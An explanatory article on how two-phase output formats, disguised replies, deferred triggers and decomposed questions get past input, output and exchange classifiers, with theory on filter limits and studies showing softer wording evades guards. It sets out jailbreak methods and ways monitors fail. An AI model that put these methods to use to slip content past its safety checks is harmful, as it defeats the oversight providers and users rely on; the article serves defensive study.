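# Two-phase output formats and safety checks on language models

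## What two-phase formats are and what each safety check sees

In a two-phase output format, the user asks a language model to give its content first in a disguised or transformed form, such as a rhyme, a piece of code or another language, and later in plain form. Most uses are innocent. Teachers ask for riddles with the answers at the bottom, and programmers ask for encoded data with a way to decode it. The formats matter for safety because many of the automatic checks that companies place around their models read only one piece of a conversation, and pieces that each look harmless can carry a forbidden meaning when combined. Using the format to get past these checks is a kind of jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold.

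Suppose a family uses an assistant built on a language model to plan a surprise trip to Lisbon for Ana. The assistant has the bookings, and its instructions forbid it to tell her the destination. Ana sends it a message that pairs a dozen cities with a dozen shops on her street, including Lisbon with the corner bakery, and asks it to recommend the shop that matches her destination. If it recommends the bakery, it reveals the destination without mentioning travel.

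### The layers a request passes

A large developer now uses several layers of safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists those for its GPT-6 Astra model, which are refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse afterwards.

Trained refusals can draw on the most text, because the model reads its standing instructions, the whole conversation and the part of the reply it has already written. Their weakness is that the same model has to follow the user's instructions and decide whether to follow them, so a request dressed up as a game about shops can lead it to play along. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which still leaves 8.5% that got past Astra's refusals. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company adds that Astra also improved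 in cases where the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request, as with Ana's stand-in. Both results come from the company's own tests.

A classifier is a separate model that reads text and labels it, here roughly as "safe" or "unsafe". An input classifier reads only the user's message. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that runs before the main model has written anything, so its label depends only on the message and the safety policy it learned in training. An output classifier reads only the reply, and an exchange classifier reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

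*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic moved from the first two kinds to the third. Its exchange classifier first assesses the incoming message by itself. As the model writes its reply, the classifier scores new tokens (word fragments) in batches, each time with the conversation so far as context. It is therefore also a streaming classifier, which scores a reply in progress and can stop it. Anthropic wanted to block universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the change was needed because the old system evaluated inputs and outputs separately, while the attacks worked by linking the two.

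Safety checks that read more text cost more to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that monitoring every interaction with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. At Google DeepMind, they instead use a probe, a very small classifier that runs on the internal activations the main model already computes. They studied probes only on users' inputs and left outputs to future work, so checks that read only part of an exchange are still a subject of current research.

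An operator can learn little from a classifier's name about which of these jobs it does. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, built a guard model that accepts a message, a reply or both, and treats message safety, reply safety and refusal detection as separate tasks. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), the guard receives the conversation in a prompt template and gives one rating to the user's input and another to the reply. Cunningham and colleagues used their input classifier as the exchange classifier by changing the text they fed it, with no special training for the new role.

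### The view of a check

A check's view is the part of the conversation it takes as input. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes two kinds of guard by their views. Given a prompt *p* and a particular model's reply *r*, a prompt-level guard computes a verdict C(*p*), while an interaction-level guard computes C(*p*, *r*). The two verdicts assess different things, because one model may refuse a prompt that another fully complies with.

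To measure how often a prompt's label differs from the label on the whole exchange, the researchers gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. A language model labelled the resulting 41,944 pairs of prompts and replies, after its labels were checked against those of two human annotators on a sample. The label on the prompt ("malicious" or not) matched the label on the exchange for 50.46% of pairs, and most mismatches were malicious prompts that had received safe replies. Some of the mismatch arises because two of the four prompt collections use "malicious" to mean an attempt to override the model's instructions, which need not be a request for anything harmful. The variation between models is harder to explain by how the prompts were labelled. At least one model gave a harmful reply to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18.

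The same study tested five classifiers with and without access to the reply. Its main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged) across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of harmful items, here 0.036. The best guard scored 0.052 on the prompt alone and 0.885 with the reply. This difference overstates the benefit of seeing the reply, because Mishra and colleagues had trained the guard on prompts with replies and then removed the replies. The other four, trained in the same way, scored 0.38 to 0.51 on prompts alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with replies, which is probably the fairer estimate of the gain. The study did not test classifiers on replies alone, so it measures what input classifiers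 miss but does not evaluate output classifiers.

For output classifiers the Lisbon example makes the point with simple arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company behind the assistant looks through its records and finds 100,000 replies that mention a corner bakery, of which 20 follow a message that makes the bakery stand for a secret. For a check that reads only the reply,

P(leak | reply) = 20 / 100,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

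For a check that also reads the message,

P(leak | reply and defining message) ≈ 1.

The figure is approximate because Ana might set up her code and then actually want bread. The reply is worded identically in both lines, but the message narrows the cases it could belong to by excluding the 99,980 innocent recommendations. Training an output classifier on more replies would not help, because even an ideal one would still give 0.02% for identical wording.

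The message alone does not show whether the assistant will leak anything. If 100 messages had set up such a code and the assistant had declined to use it in 80 cases, an input classifier could estimate the chance of a leak at 20% and no higher. Mishra and colleagues found this gap between bad prompts and bad outcomes.

Cunningham and colleagues observe that some disguised replies make no sense without the corresponding input, but that many others, including standard encodings, make sense on their own. A classifier can learn to read Portuguese or a well-known encoding once and then do so in any reply, because the rules for reading them are public. The rules for Ana's code exist only in her message, so a classifier needs that message to read the reply.

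### Three patterns

In the first pattern, disguise followed by restoration, the request sets out a format and perhaps a key, and the reply carries the content in disguise. The plain form appears later in the same reply, in another reply, or only in the reader's mind. Cunningham and colleagues call the disguised reply an output obfuscation attack. They also describe the input-side counterpart, the reconstruction attack, in which the user scatters a harmful request through a larger harmless text for the model to reassemble. Such requests often become detectable only when the model starts to put the pieces together in its reply, after an input classifier has already run.

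In deferred activation, an early message or file sets up an instruction, and a later, innocent-looking phrase invokes it. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, has entries for the components in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. *Triggered* covers planted instructions that a later user action or event sets off. *Activation Triggers* lists things that can start an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools), including keywords, incoming emails and newly added documents. In *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, MITRE warns that planted text may persist for a long time and affect several users. Ana could put her list of shops in the shared family calendar, with a note that it applies whenever someone asks about breakfast, and ask about breakfast a week later.

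A week's delay between the two phases is a problem even for an exchange classifier, which usually sees only the current conversation. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which an agent stores an instruction in its memory during one session and carries it out in another, after the original conversation is gone. A check on the second session can find the instruction only if its input includes what the agent loads from memory.

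A decomposition attack needs no disguise. The attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, makes them in plain language and gets plain answers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) sets four conditions for a genuine case. The whole task must be harmful, it must require a sequence of dependent steps, and no step may be harmful by itself. The whole task must also be too difficult for a weak model without safeguards, since otherwise the attacker would use that model instead.

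Suppose Ana has narrowed the trip down to 64 cities. She asks questions such as whether the destination uses the euro, whether it has trams, and whether the flight takes under three hours. If each answer halves the list, the first leaves 32 candidates and the sixth leaves only Lisbon. No single exchange names Lisbon or comes close, so an exchange classifier that judges them one by one has nothing to flag. A stateful monitor could notice the pattern because it carries information from one request to the next. But Kothamasu and colleagues point out that the steps need not share a conversation, and that an attacker may spread them over several accounts or over models from different companies.

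The patterns also mix in practice. For example, one step of a decomposed task writes an instruction to a file, and a later step refers to it.

| Pattern | Where the meaning becomes visible | View that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise with a public key, such as a standard encoding | In the reply, for any reader able to decode it | The reply alone, if the classifier can decode it |
| Disguise with a key agreed in the conversation | In the message and the reply taken together | The exchange |
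| Disguise with the plain version further down | In the later part of the same reply | The whole reply |
| Deferred activation | When the later phrase meets the stored instruction | The later exchange plus the earlier message, file or memory |
| Decomposition | When someone adds up the answers | All the related requests, across conversations if need be |

### When the plain version is in the same reply

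As the third row of the table shows, the disguise doesn't help against an output classifier that reads the whole reply before anyone else sees it. If the assistant recommends the corner bakery and then ends with a line explaining that this means Lisbon, the city's name is in the text the classifier reads. This row is easy to overlook because discussions of these formats tend to treat the disguise as what defeats the safeguards.

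So the format must have its effect elsewhere, possibly on the model's own refusal. The assistant would decline to name the city if Ana asked outright, but it may start the shop game and then give the plain answer as the last step of a task it has already begun. Whether the reply then reaches her depends on whether the system has an output check, and a system that relies on an input classifier has none.

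The format can also get past a check that reads one part at a time. A classifier that scores passages separately may pass the bakery passage and flag only the Lisbon one. If the service shows text as the model writes it, Ana has already read the bakery passage by the time the reply stops, and since she has the list of shops, stopping it then is too late. If the restoration happens in a separate reply, a check that isn't given the earlier turns may classify it as ordinary translation.

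If the user restores the plain version instead, it never appears in text that passes through the provider's systems, and only the link between message and reply can reveal the leak. The exchange classifier has its clearest advantage over an output classifier in this case. Anthropic's human testers found serious breaks less than half as often per attempt after the switch to the exchange classifier, though the tests did not isolate this kind of case.

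A demonstration in which a bare model completes a two-phase reply, including the plain version, is therefore evidence about the model's refusals. It does not establish that a service with an output check on the whole reply would have delivered the text.

### Attack success rate and false-positive rate

Most of the evidence on these questions is reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automatic judge counts as having obtained the harmful content. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows, among other problems, that studies calculate this rate differently. Some sample a single reply per harmful question, while others sample hundreds and count the question as a success if any reply succeeds. An attack that works 1% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98 of working at least once in 392 tries, so the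 same weakness can appear as 1% in one paper and 98% in another.

The judge brings in errors of its own. If α is the true rate of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes, then the expected result is

E(attack success rate) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge's errors are distributed differently on the two systems, the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. Disguised replies can cause this kind of error, because a judge's verdict also depends on which parts of the exchange it sees. A judge that reads the reply to Ana without her message will record a harmless tip about bread and count the attack as unsuccessful.

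Some attack success rates describe a whole system rather than the model alone. When Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, they graded the complete reply for harm but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier had flagged the reply at any point while the model was writing it. This rate can be low even if the model itself often complied.

A check's false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful traffic that it misses. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the thresholds in their first comparison so that each system refused 0.1%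 of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This is a refusal rate over all traffic, but it is close to the false-positive rate as long as almost all of the traffic is harmless.

A single average error rate can still mislead. Kramár and colleagues measure false positives separately for unrelated everyday requests, harmless requests close to the forbidden topic, conversations of several turns and very long inputs, and they measure false negatives by type of attack. In cybersecurity, harmless requests close to the topic are hard to classify because defensive work looks much like an attack. OpenAI warns that its safeguards for Astra may occasionally interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

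An output classifier that blocks stand-ins can quickly use up an allowance of 0.1%. Suppose the 100,000 replies about corner bakeries are part of a total of 100 million. Blocking all of them would catch the 20 leaks, but it would also block 99,980 harmless replies. This would use nearly all of the allowance on a single phrase, and Ana could then switch to the florist. An exchange classifier that recognised the defining messages would need only about 20 flags.

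## Theory: what a check of the text alone cannot decide

The output classifier in the Lisbon example fails because a leak and an innocent tip about bread have the same wording. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, asked whether any filter could avoid failures of this kind. They define a filter as a function *f* that receives a string *x*, which may be a user's message or a model's reply. If *P* is the set of strings that the provider permits, then

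f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is a permitted replacement such as a refusal.

The definition leaves open how the provider decides what belongs in P. A syntactic rule, such as a list of banned words, depends only on the characters, so a computer can apply it by searching the text. A semantic rule depends on what the text means or does. The rule against telling Ana the destination is semantic because it covers the word "Lisbon", a riddle whose answer is Lisbon and, once she has sent her list of shops, a mention of the corner bakery. The paper's two theorems concern semantic rules.

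### Rice's theorem and rules about programs

A provider may want to forbid its language model from writing code that acts as malware. Glukhov and colleagues treat this as a question about Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any algorithm. By Rice's theorem, from 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have the property and others lack it.

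The standard proof, given in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program prints "Lisbon". To find out whether some program Q stops, they could write a new program that runs Q, discards its output and then prints "Lisbon". The new program prints "Lisbon" if and only if Q stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

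*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) extends the argument from programs to any rule about outputs. It assumes a model that can produce every finite string. For such a model, a guard that blocks all forbidden strings and passes all permitted ones exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden. Without such an algorithm, every guard errs on infinitely many strings, and a guard that blocks every forbidden string also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) adds that no finite blacklist of programs can rule out a behaviour, because infinitely many programs share it.

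These results give little information about how often a filter fails. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns the number of strings and gives no lower bound on the average error. A guard could err on infinitely many programs that no user ever asks for.

Glukhov and colleagues also concede that Rice's theorem does not technically apply to real systems, whose inputs, outputs and memory are all limited. A limit on length leaves only finitely many strings, so a table could in principle hold the correct verdict on each. For replies of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, far too many to build in practice. Glukhov and colleagues also cite the record of malware detection, where malware writers actively try to evade the detectors, and this is better evidence that the problem stays hard. In a later version of the paper, *Fundamental Limitations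 of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) add that attackers may be unable to find the undecidable cases reliably, so demanding perfect verification may be too conservative.

Proofs about individual programs are also still possible despite undecidability. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) cites verified software, where engineers prove that a particular program behaves as specified. A provider could in principle release only code with such a proof, but it would then withhold much safe code that lacks one.

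For two-phase formats, the argument matters mostly for input checks. A message that tells the model how to transform its reply is a small program, and Glukhov and colleagues note that in general the only way to determine a program's result is to run it. Ana's list of shops is easy to run, but input classification is harder when the instructions are long or depend on text the model has not yet written.

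### The reversible-transformation theorem

The 2023 paper's other theorem still holds when length is limited, and it is more closely related to two-phase output formats. It depends on three assumptions.

1. *Invariance.* A reversible transformation *g* turns each string into a different one in a way that someone can undo. If a reply *x* is forbidden, then *g(x)* is forbidden too for a user who knows how to undo *g*, because that user receives the same content.
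2. *Capability.* The model can apply to its reply any such transformation that the user specifies.
3. *Ignorance.* The check reads the reply without knowing which transformation, if any, the user can undo.

From these, Glukhov and colleagues derive that the set of permitted replies is either empty or contains every possible reply.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the provider permits some replies and forbids others. Let *w* be any permitted reply and *y* any forbidden one. The published proof uses a one-to-one mapping (a bijection) between whole sets of replies, but one reply from each side is enough. Some reversible transformation swaps *w* and *y* and leaves everything else unchanged. By the capability assumption, a model that would have written *y* can write *w* instead. By invariance, *w* is then forbidden for a user who knows the swap, and the check cannot rule out that the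 current user knows it. So *w* must be forbidden, which contradicts the assumption that it was permitted. The same reasoning applies to every permitted reply, so a provider that forbids any reply must forbid them all. The only alternative is to permit every reply.

Suppose a system has only four possible replies, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the provider forbids only *d*.

| Reply that the check reads | Agreement under which it conveys *d* |
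|---|---|
| *a* | *a* and *d* swap places |
| *b* | *b* and *d* swap places |
| *c* | *c* and *d* swap places |
| *d* | None needed |

A check that reads only *a* cannot rule out the agreement in the first row, and the same goes for *b* and *c*. It must either block all four replies or give up on blocking *d*. If it has also read a message that sets up the swap of *a* and *d*, it can block those two and pass *b* and *c*.

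Glukhov and colleagues did not study filters that combine inputs and outputs, and they say that the theorem would not apply to them. The theorem is therefore about output classifiers. An exchange classifier avoids this limit whenever the conversation contains the rule in a form the classifier can work out, but neither kind of classifier has access to a rule that the user and the model share from outside the conversation.

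The theorem is also a worst-case result, because it treats every reply that could carry forbidden content as if it did. Real classifiers work with probabilities. The recommendation of the corner bakery had a 0.02% chance of being a leak, and a sensible operator would let it through, but the theorem's assumptions treat that chance as certainty. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it contains no probabilities, so an operator cannot use it to estimate whether an output classifier will miss one disguised reply in a thousand or nearly all of them.

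The capability assumption is an idealisation too. In 2023 the authors noted that language models often make mistakes in arithmetic, and they expected tools such as code interpreters to solve this problem. By 2024 they reported that GPT-4 was already good at encrypting its replies without tools. Experiments are needed to measure how much quality models lose when they disguise their answers.

The proof also assumes that both replies are known when the swap is chosen, but an actual user who already had the forbidden reply would not need to ask for it. Ana could draw up her list because she knew that the secret was one of a dozen cities. Someone who wants a long text they have never seen needs a general rule, such as replacing each letter with another, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers would normally need such a rule. A check can flag the resulting gibberish by its appearance alone,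 but it would then also flag the encoded data that programmers ask for.

### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

Both theorems are about judging one string. The 2023 paper's composition argument is about several, and it applies even to purely syntactic rules. A forbidden text *w* usually has parts *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ that are harmless by themselves, together with a structure *S* that says how they fit:

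w = S(e₁, …, eₙ).

A user who knows *S* can therefore mount a decomposition attack, which Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompting. A filter that checks one part at a time correctly passes each one, so making it more accurate does not help. Glukhov and colleagues credit the novelist Isaac Asimov with an early version, in which several robots forbidden to harm people each perform an innocent-looking task and together poison someone.

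Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the smallest formal case. One agent has capability *u*₁, another has *u*₂, and the only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together yield a forbidden capability *f*. The two agents can therefore reach *f* together, though neither can alone. Ana's trick has this form, with her list as *u*₁, the recommendation as *u*₂ and the destination as *f*. Spera concedes that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera also works for a company and has a provisional patent on related methods.

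The paper's data come from 900 recorded tasks in two public benchmarks of tool use. In 42.6% of them, some step needed several earlier results at once. Such steps are therefore common in ordinary work, but the figure doesn't measure how often harmless parts combine into something harmful. Spera also shows, in the defender's favour, that a simple algorithm can quickly find everything a group of agents can reach together if it is given a complete list of capabilities and rules. In this model, the hard part is getting that complete list.

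The composition argument requires a user who knows *S*, which can be a demanding assumption. Every text consists of letters, and any useful model must be free to write letters, but a person who knows which letters to request in which order already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the practical risk has to be judged case by case. They also show that strict limits on output are not enough on their own, because a system limited to two replies can still reveal one yes-or-no fact at a time if the model follows the user's instructions about when to give each reply.

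### Measuring what harmless-looking answers give away

If forbidden knowledge can arrive in pieces, a yes-or-no verdict on each reply is the wrong unit of measurement. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose to measure how far the answers shift the user's beliefs. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the user gives to the forbidden answer beforehand, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

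p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% like a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by *p*₁ gives more weight to users who end up nearly certain. For Ana, who starts with 64 equally likely cities and halves the list with each question, the formula gives these values with logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is the bit:

| Answers so far | Cities left | Belief in Lisbon | Total leakage in bits |
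|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 3.1% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 16 | 6.3% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | 6.00 |

After three answers, Ana has done half the narrowing, but the leakage measured so far is about a sixteenth of its final value. A monitor that waited until the measured leakage looked alarming would have only a question or two left to act.

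The paper then describes what a provider could guarantee. If the average leakage from any single reply is at most ε for every set of starting beliefs the provider plans for, then the leakage over *k* separate requests is at most *k*ε plus a term for dependence between the replies. That term is zero when, for example, one true fact determines all the replies, as the destination determines all the answers to Ana.

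A system can reach a chosen ε by withholding replies at random. It gives its real reply with probability *t* and otherwise returns an empty one, where *t* is the smaller of 1 and ε divided by the most that any single reply could leak. The decision to withhold must not depend on the reply's content, since an assistant that withheld its reply only when the answer was Lisbon would reveal the answer by doing so.

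This guarantee greatly reduces usefulness. With 64 equally likely cities, the most revealing reply is a "yes" to "Is it Lisbon?", which leaks 6 bits. To hold six requests to 0.6 bits in total, ε must be 0.1, and *t* is 0.1 / 6, or one real reply in sixty. The same rate applies to everyone else who asks a question covered by the mechanism, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that usefulness falls in exactly this proportion if empty replies are worthless. The guarantee also covers only the planned number of requests. Using ten accounts would raise the bound from 0.6 bits to 6, the full size of the secret.

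Other mechanisms may do better than random silence, but the paper proves a general limit on them. When an innocent user wants to know much the same thing as a malicious one, any mechanism that keeps ε small also keeps the innocent user's gain small. This overlap is hard to avoid in subjects such as chemistry, where a provider would also struggle to specify what its users already believe. In a small experiment with multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, split questions leaked more information than an established automated jailbreak in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

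### Filters with less computing power than the model

The undecidability argument and the reversible-transformation theorem hold no matter how fast a filter runs. Speed matters in practice because providers want filters that use much less compute than the model they guard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on filters from this difference in compute, and *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) is the final version of that paper.

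Their main theorem, about input filters, assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are easy to create but take a preset amount of computation to solve, however many processors work on them. The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts are varied, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's internals. Under these conditions, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones. The harmful prompts look ordinary, so a filter cannot catch them by looking for gibberish. Users need no secret agreement with the model, whereas the reversible-transformation theorem requires them to know something the check does not.

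The 2025 preprint includes variants in which the model cooperates with malicious users through a cryptographic key. These variants rest on weaker assumptions and apply to much more powerful filters. Another theorem extends the result to filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, if a hidden statistical mark in the text can survive the rewriting.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about outputs, which covers the exchange classifiers that the 2023 result did not. The filter receives both the prompt and the answer and may even run for longer than the model. They construct a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell from safe ones. Harm, as the theorem defines it, may take far more computation to assess than the model or the filter has available, as with a business plan whose damage becomes apparent only after someone carries it out. Ball and colleagues say that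 an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise in an answer. A two-phase reply that ends by naming Lisbon in plain words is one of these easy cases.

The main objection to these theorems is that they prove only that there exists a model on which the filter fails. A filter that has to work for every conceivable model will fail on one designed to defeat it, and the 2025 preprint describes its own models' behavior as contrived. Ball and colleagues reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks, and cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that thieves used in 2016 to take more than $60 million. This is a reason to take the construction seriously, but an operator cannot infer from it how often a lightweight filter fails on the model it actually guards.

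Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. That goes further than the theorem, which covers only fast filters without access to the model's internals. Google DeepMind's probes are small but read the model's internals, so the theorem does not cover them. It is an open question whether they would work against such prompts.

### Remedies that do not depend on reading for meaning

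Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating filtering as a problem of computer security, a field where people are used to managing problems that have no complete solution. Their most restrictive proposal is to limit the system to a list of replies that people have vetted in advance, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]". The list is finite, so the provider can check every entry, and disguised text is very unlikely to match an entry by accident. But the list excludes many harmless replies, and in the limit the model becomes a lookup table. Checking every combination of entries, as the composition argument would require, could be impractical. The blanks also need care, because Ana's code still works if "I recommend [shop]" is on the list and the model chooses the shop.

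Access control regulates what each part of a system can reach. Glukhov and colleagues assign levels of trust to users, models, tools and files, and a tool carries out instructions only from a source at its own level or higher. Ana's family could keep the bookings where the assistant cannot read them while it talks to her. No code or series of questions would then extract the destination, because the model would not have it. But the assistant also could not tell her whether to pack a coat. Glukhov and colleagues accept that such restrictions make a system less useful, and suggest vetted replies to let some information through.

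Amer and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about AI agents. A monitor that observes every action and can stop it before it happens can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions. "Do not open the bookings during a conversation with Ana" is such a rule, and applying it doesn't require interpreting any text.

Access control is much weaker when the dangerous knowledge is part of the model itself. A provider can restrict access to a file of bookings, but what a model learned about chemistry in training is present in every conversation. User monitoring, the 2023 paper's remaining suggestion, is more relevant in that case because it can at least connect requests from one account. The paper calls it a standard security measure but doesn't work out what it would have to record or how many innocent users it would flag.

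## Controlled tests with disguised and translated content

Researchers can measure how often a real classifier fails and how good an answer a model can give while disguising its output, neither of which can be determined from an impossibility theorem. To test safeguards, they put the same request to a model and its monitors in several wordings and count the refusals and flags. They test the answers by asking questions with known solutions and comparing the model's accuracy with and without a disguise.

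### Softer wording

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors that judge a request before the model answers it. Developers usually rate such monitors by recall, the share of harmful requests they flag. But a flag adds little if the model would have refused anyway, so Karne also measured recall on only the harmful requests the model would answer.

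The test uses 647 harmful requests from three public collections, each written in three versions that differ only in how openly they state their aim. For Ana, the blunt version might be "Tell me the secret destination", the direct one "Which city are we flying to?", and the indirect one a remark that she would like to buy the right guidebook. Two language models checked that the versions kept the same intent. Two human annotators confirmed this, although they were less consistent at distinguishing direct versions from blunt ones.

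Karne submitted each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted it as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Allowing eight tries raises the counts, but Karne applied the same rule to all three versions, so it is unlikely to explain the 28-fold difference between the blunt and indirect requests.

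An indirect request may be milder than the blunt original, in which case the model could be right to answer it. To check this, Karne had the answers graded against the original request instead of the softened wording. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful, and human annotators rated nearly all of them harmful too.

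The monitors flagged fewer requests when the model answered more of them. Four of the seven monitors are text guards, which read only the words of the request. Karne set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts.

| Guard | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Flagged among the 307 indirect requests the model refused | Flagged among the 340 indirect requests it answered | Share of the guard's flags on indirect requests that the model refused anyway |
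|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | about 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | about 66% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | about 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | about 51% |

The last column, which follows from the two before it, suggests that the paper's title is too sweeping. The title describes Llama Guard 3 well. But about half of the indirect requests that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged were ones the model would have answered, so that guard adds a good deal of protection. On blunt requests, the title would be true even of a perfect guard, because the model refused 635 of the 647 and left only 12 for a guard to catch.

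A guard can do well on a standard metric and still miss many indirect requests. WildGuard gives a random indirect request a higher score than a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, but it misses 46% of the indirect requests because many of them score above most harmless text and still fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. Even when Karne allowed the guards to flag 10% of harmless prompts, they let through more than a third of the 344 requests.

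### Why several layers can miss the same request

The other three monitors, which were probes that read Gemma's internal activations, did no better than most of the text guards. Each probe let through 259 to 270 of the 344 requests, while the text guards let through 153 to 321. This is a poor result for probes as input checks, but these were research probes that Karne trained or rebuilt, and companies may run better ones.

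Operators often combine monitors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard made their mistakes independently, they would both miss about

344 × (177 / 344) × (153 / 344) ≈ 79

of the requests. The best pair of any two monitors in the study missed 108, and it got there only by flagging more harmless text. Its false-positive rate was 1.8%, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 at that rate. All seven monitors together, limited to a joint rate of 1%, missed 184, which is worse than the best single monitor. A safety case that multiplies the failure rates of its layers would therefore be too optimistic about requests like these.

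Karne's explanation is that the model and its monitors both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Researchers can find a direction in a language model's activations along which harmful requests tend to lie further out than harmless ones, and they can use a request's position along it to measure how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. When Karne softened a request, Gemma's reading on this measure fell, and for the 344 requests the drop was 3.8 standard deviations, based on the spread of harmless prompts. The model then answered, and a probe built on the same measure did not flag the request.

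Karne also calculated the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on indirect and blunt versions of requests, then added it to the guard's activations on indirect requests without changing their text. The guard had flagged 26% of the requests that the model answered, and after the change it flagged all of them. A shift calculated only from softer and blunter wordings of harmless requests worked nearly as well. This is fairly strong evidence that explicitness itself affects the verdict, at least in this guard.

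Training can correct much of this. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, its recall on the requests that the model answers rose from 24% to 98%. With the same training data minus the rewordings, recall reached only 42%. But the fine-tuned guard also flagged more harmless text, especially text that was phrased indirectly. Adding harmless requests in the three wordings removed the false positives on indirect phrasing but lowered recall to 89%. The guard also improved on benchmarks it had not seen in training. That improvement matters more than the 89% recall because Karne used the same method to produce the training and test wordings.

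A more familiar remedy is to train a guard on harmless requests that sound harmful. In Karne's experiment, this erased all the gains on outside benchmarks because the guard learned to discount indirect phrasing. An operator who retrains a classifier to reduce complaints about false alarms could make the same mistake without noticing if the test set contains mostly blunt requests.

All seven monitors checked only the request, not the model's answer. Karne's numbers therefore apply to systems that rely on an input check and the model's own refusals.

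### One added sentence

Softening a request changes all of it, but a small addition can also be enough. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight safety judges under the same policy and the same attacks. Five were general-purpose language models instructed to grade the input, two were small open classifiers, and one was Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities for questions the developer sets in advance. The test of user-request moderation used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

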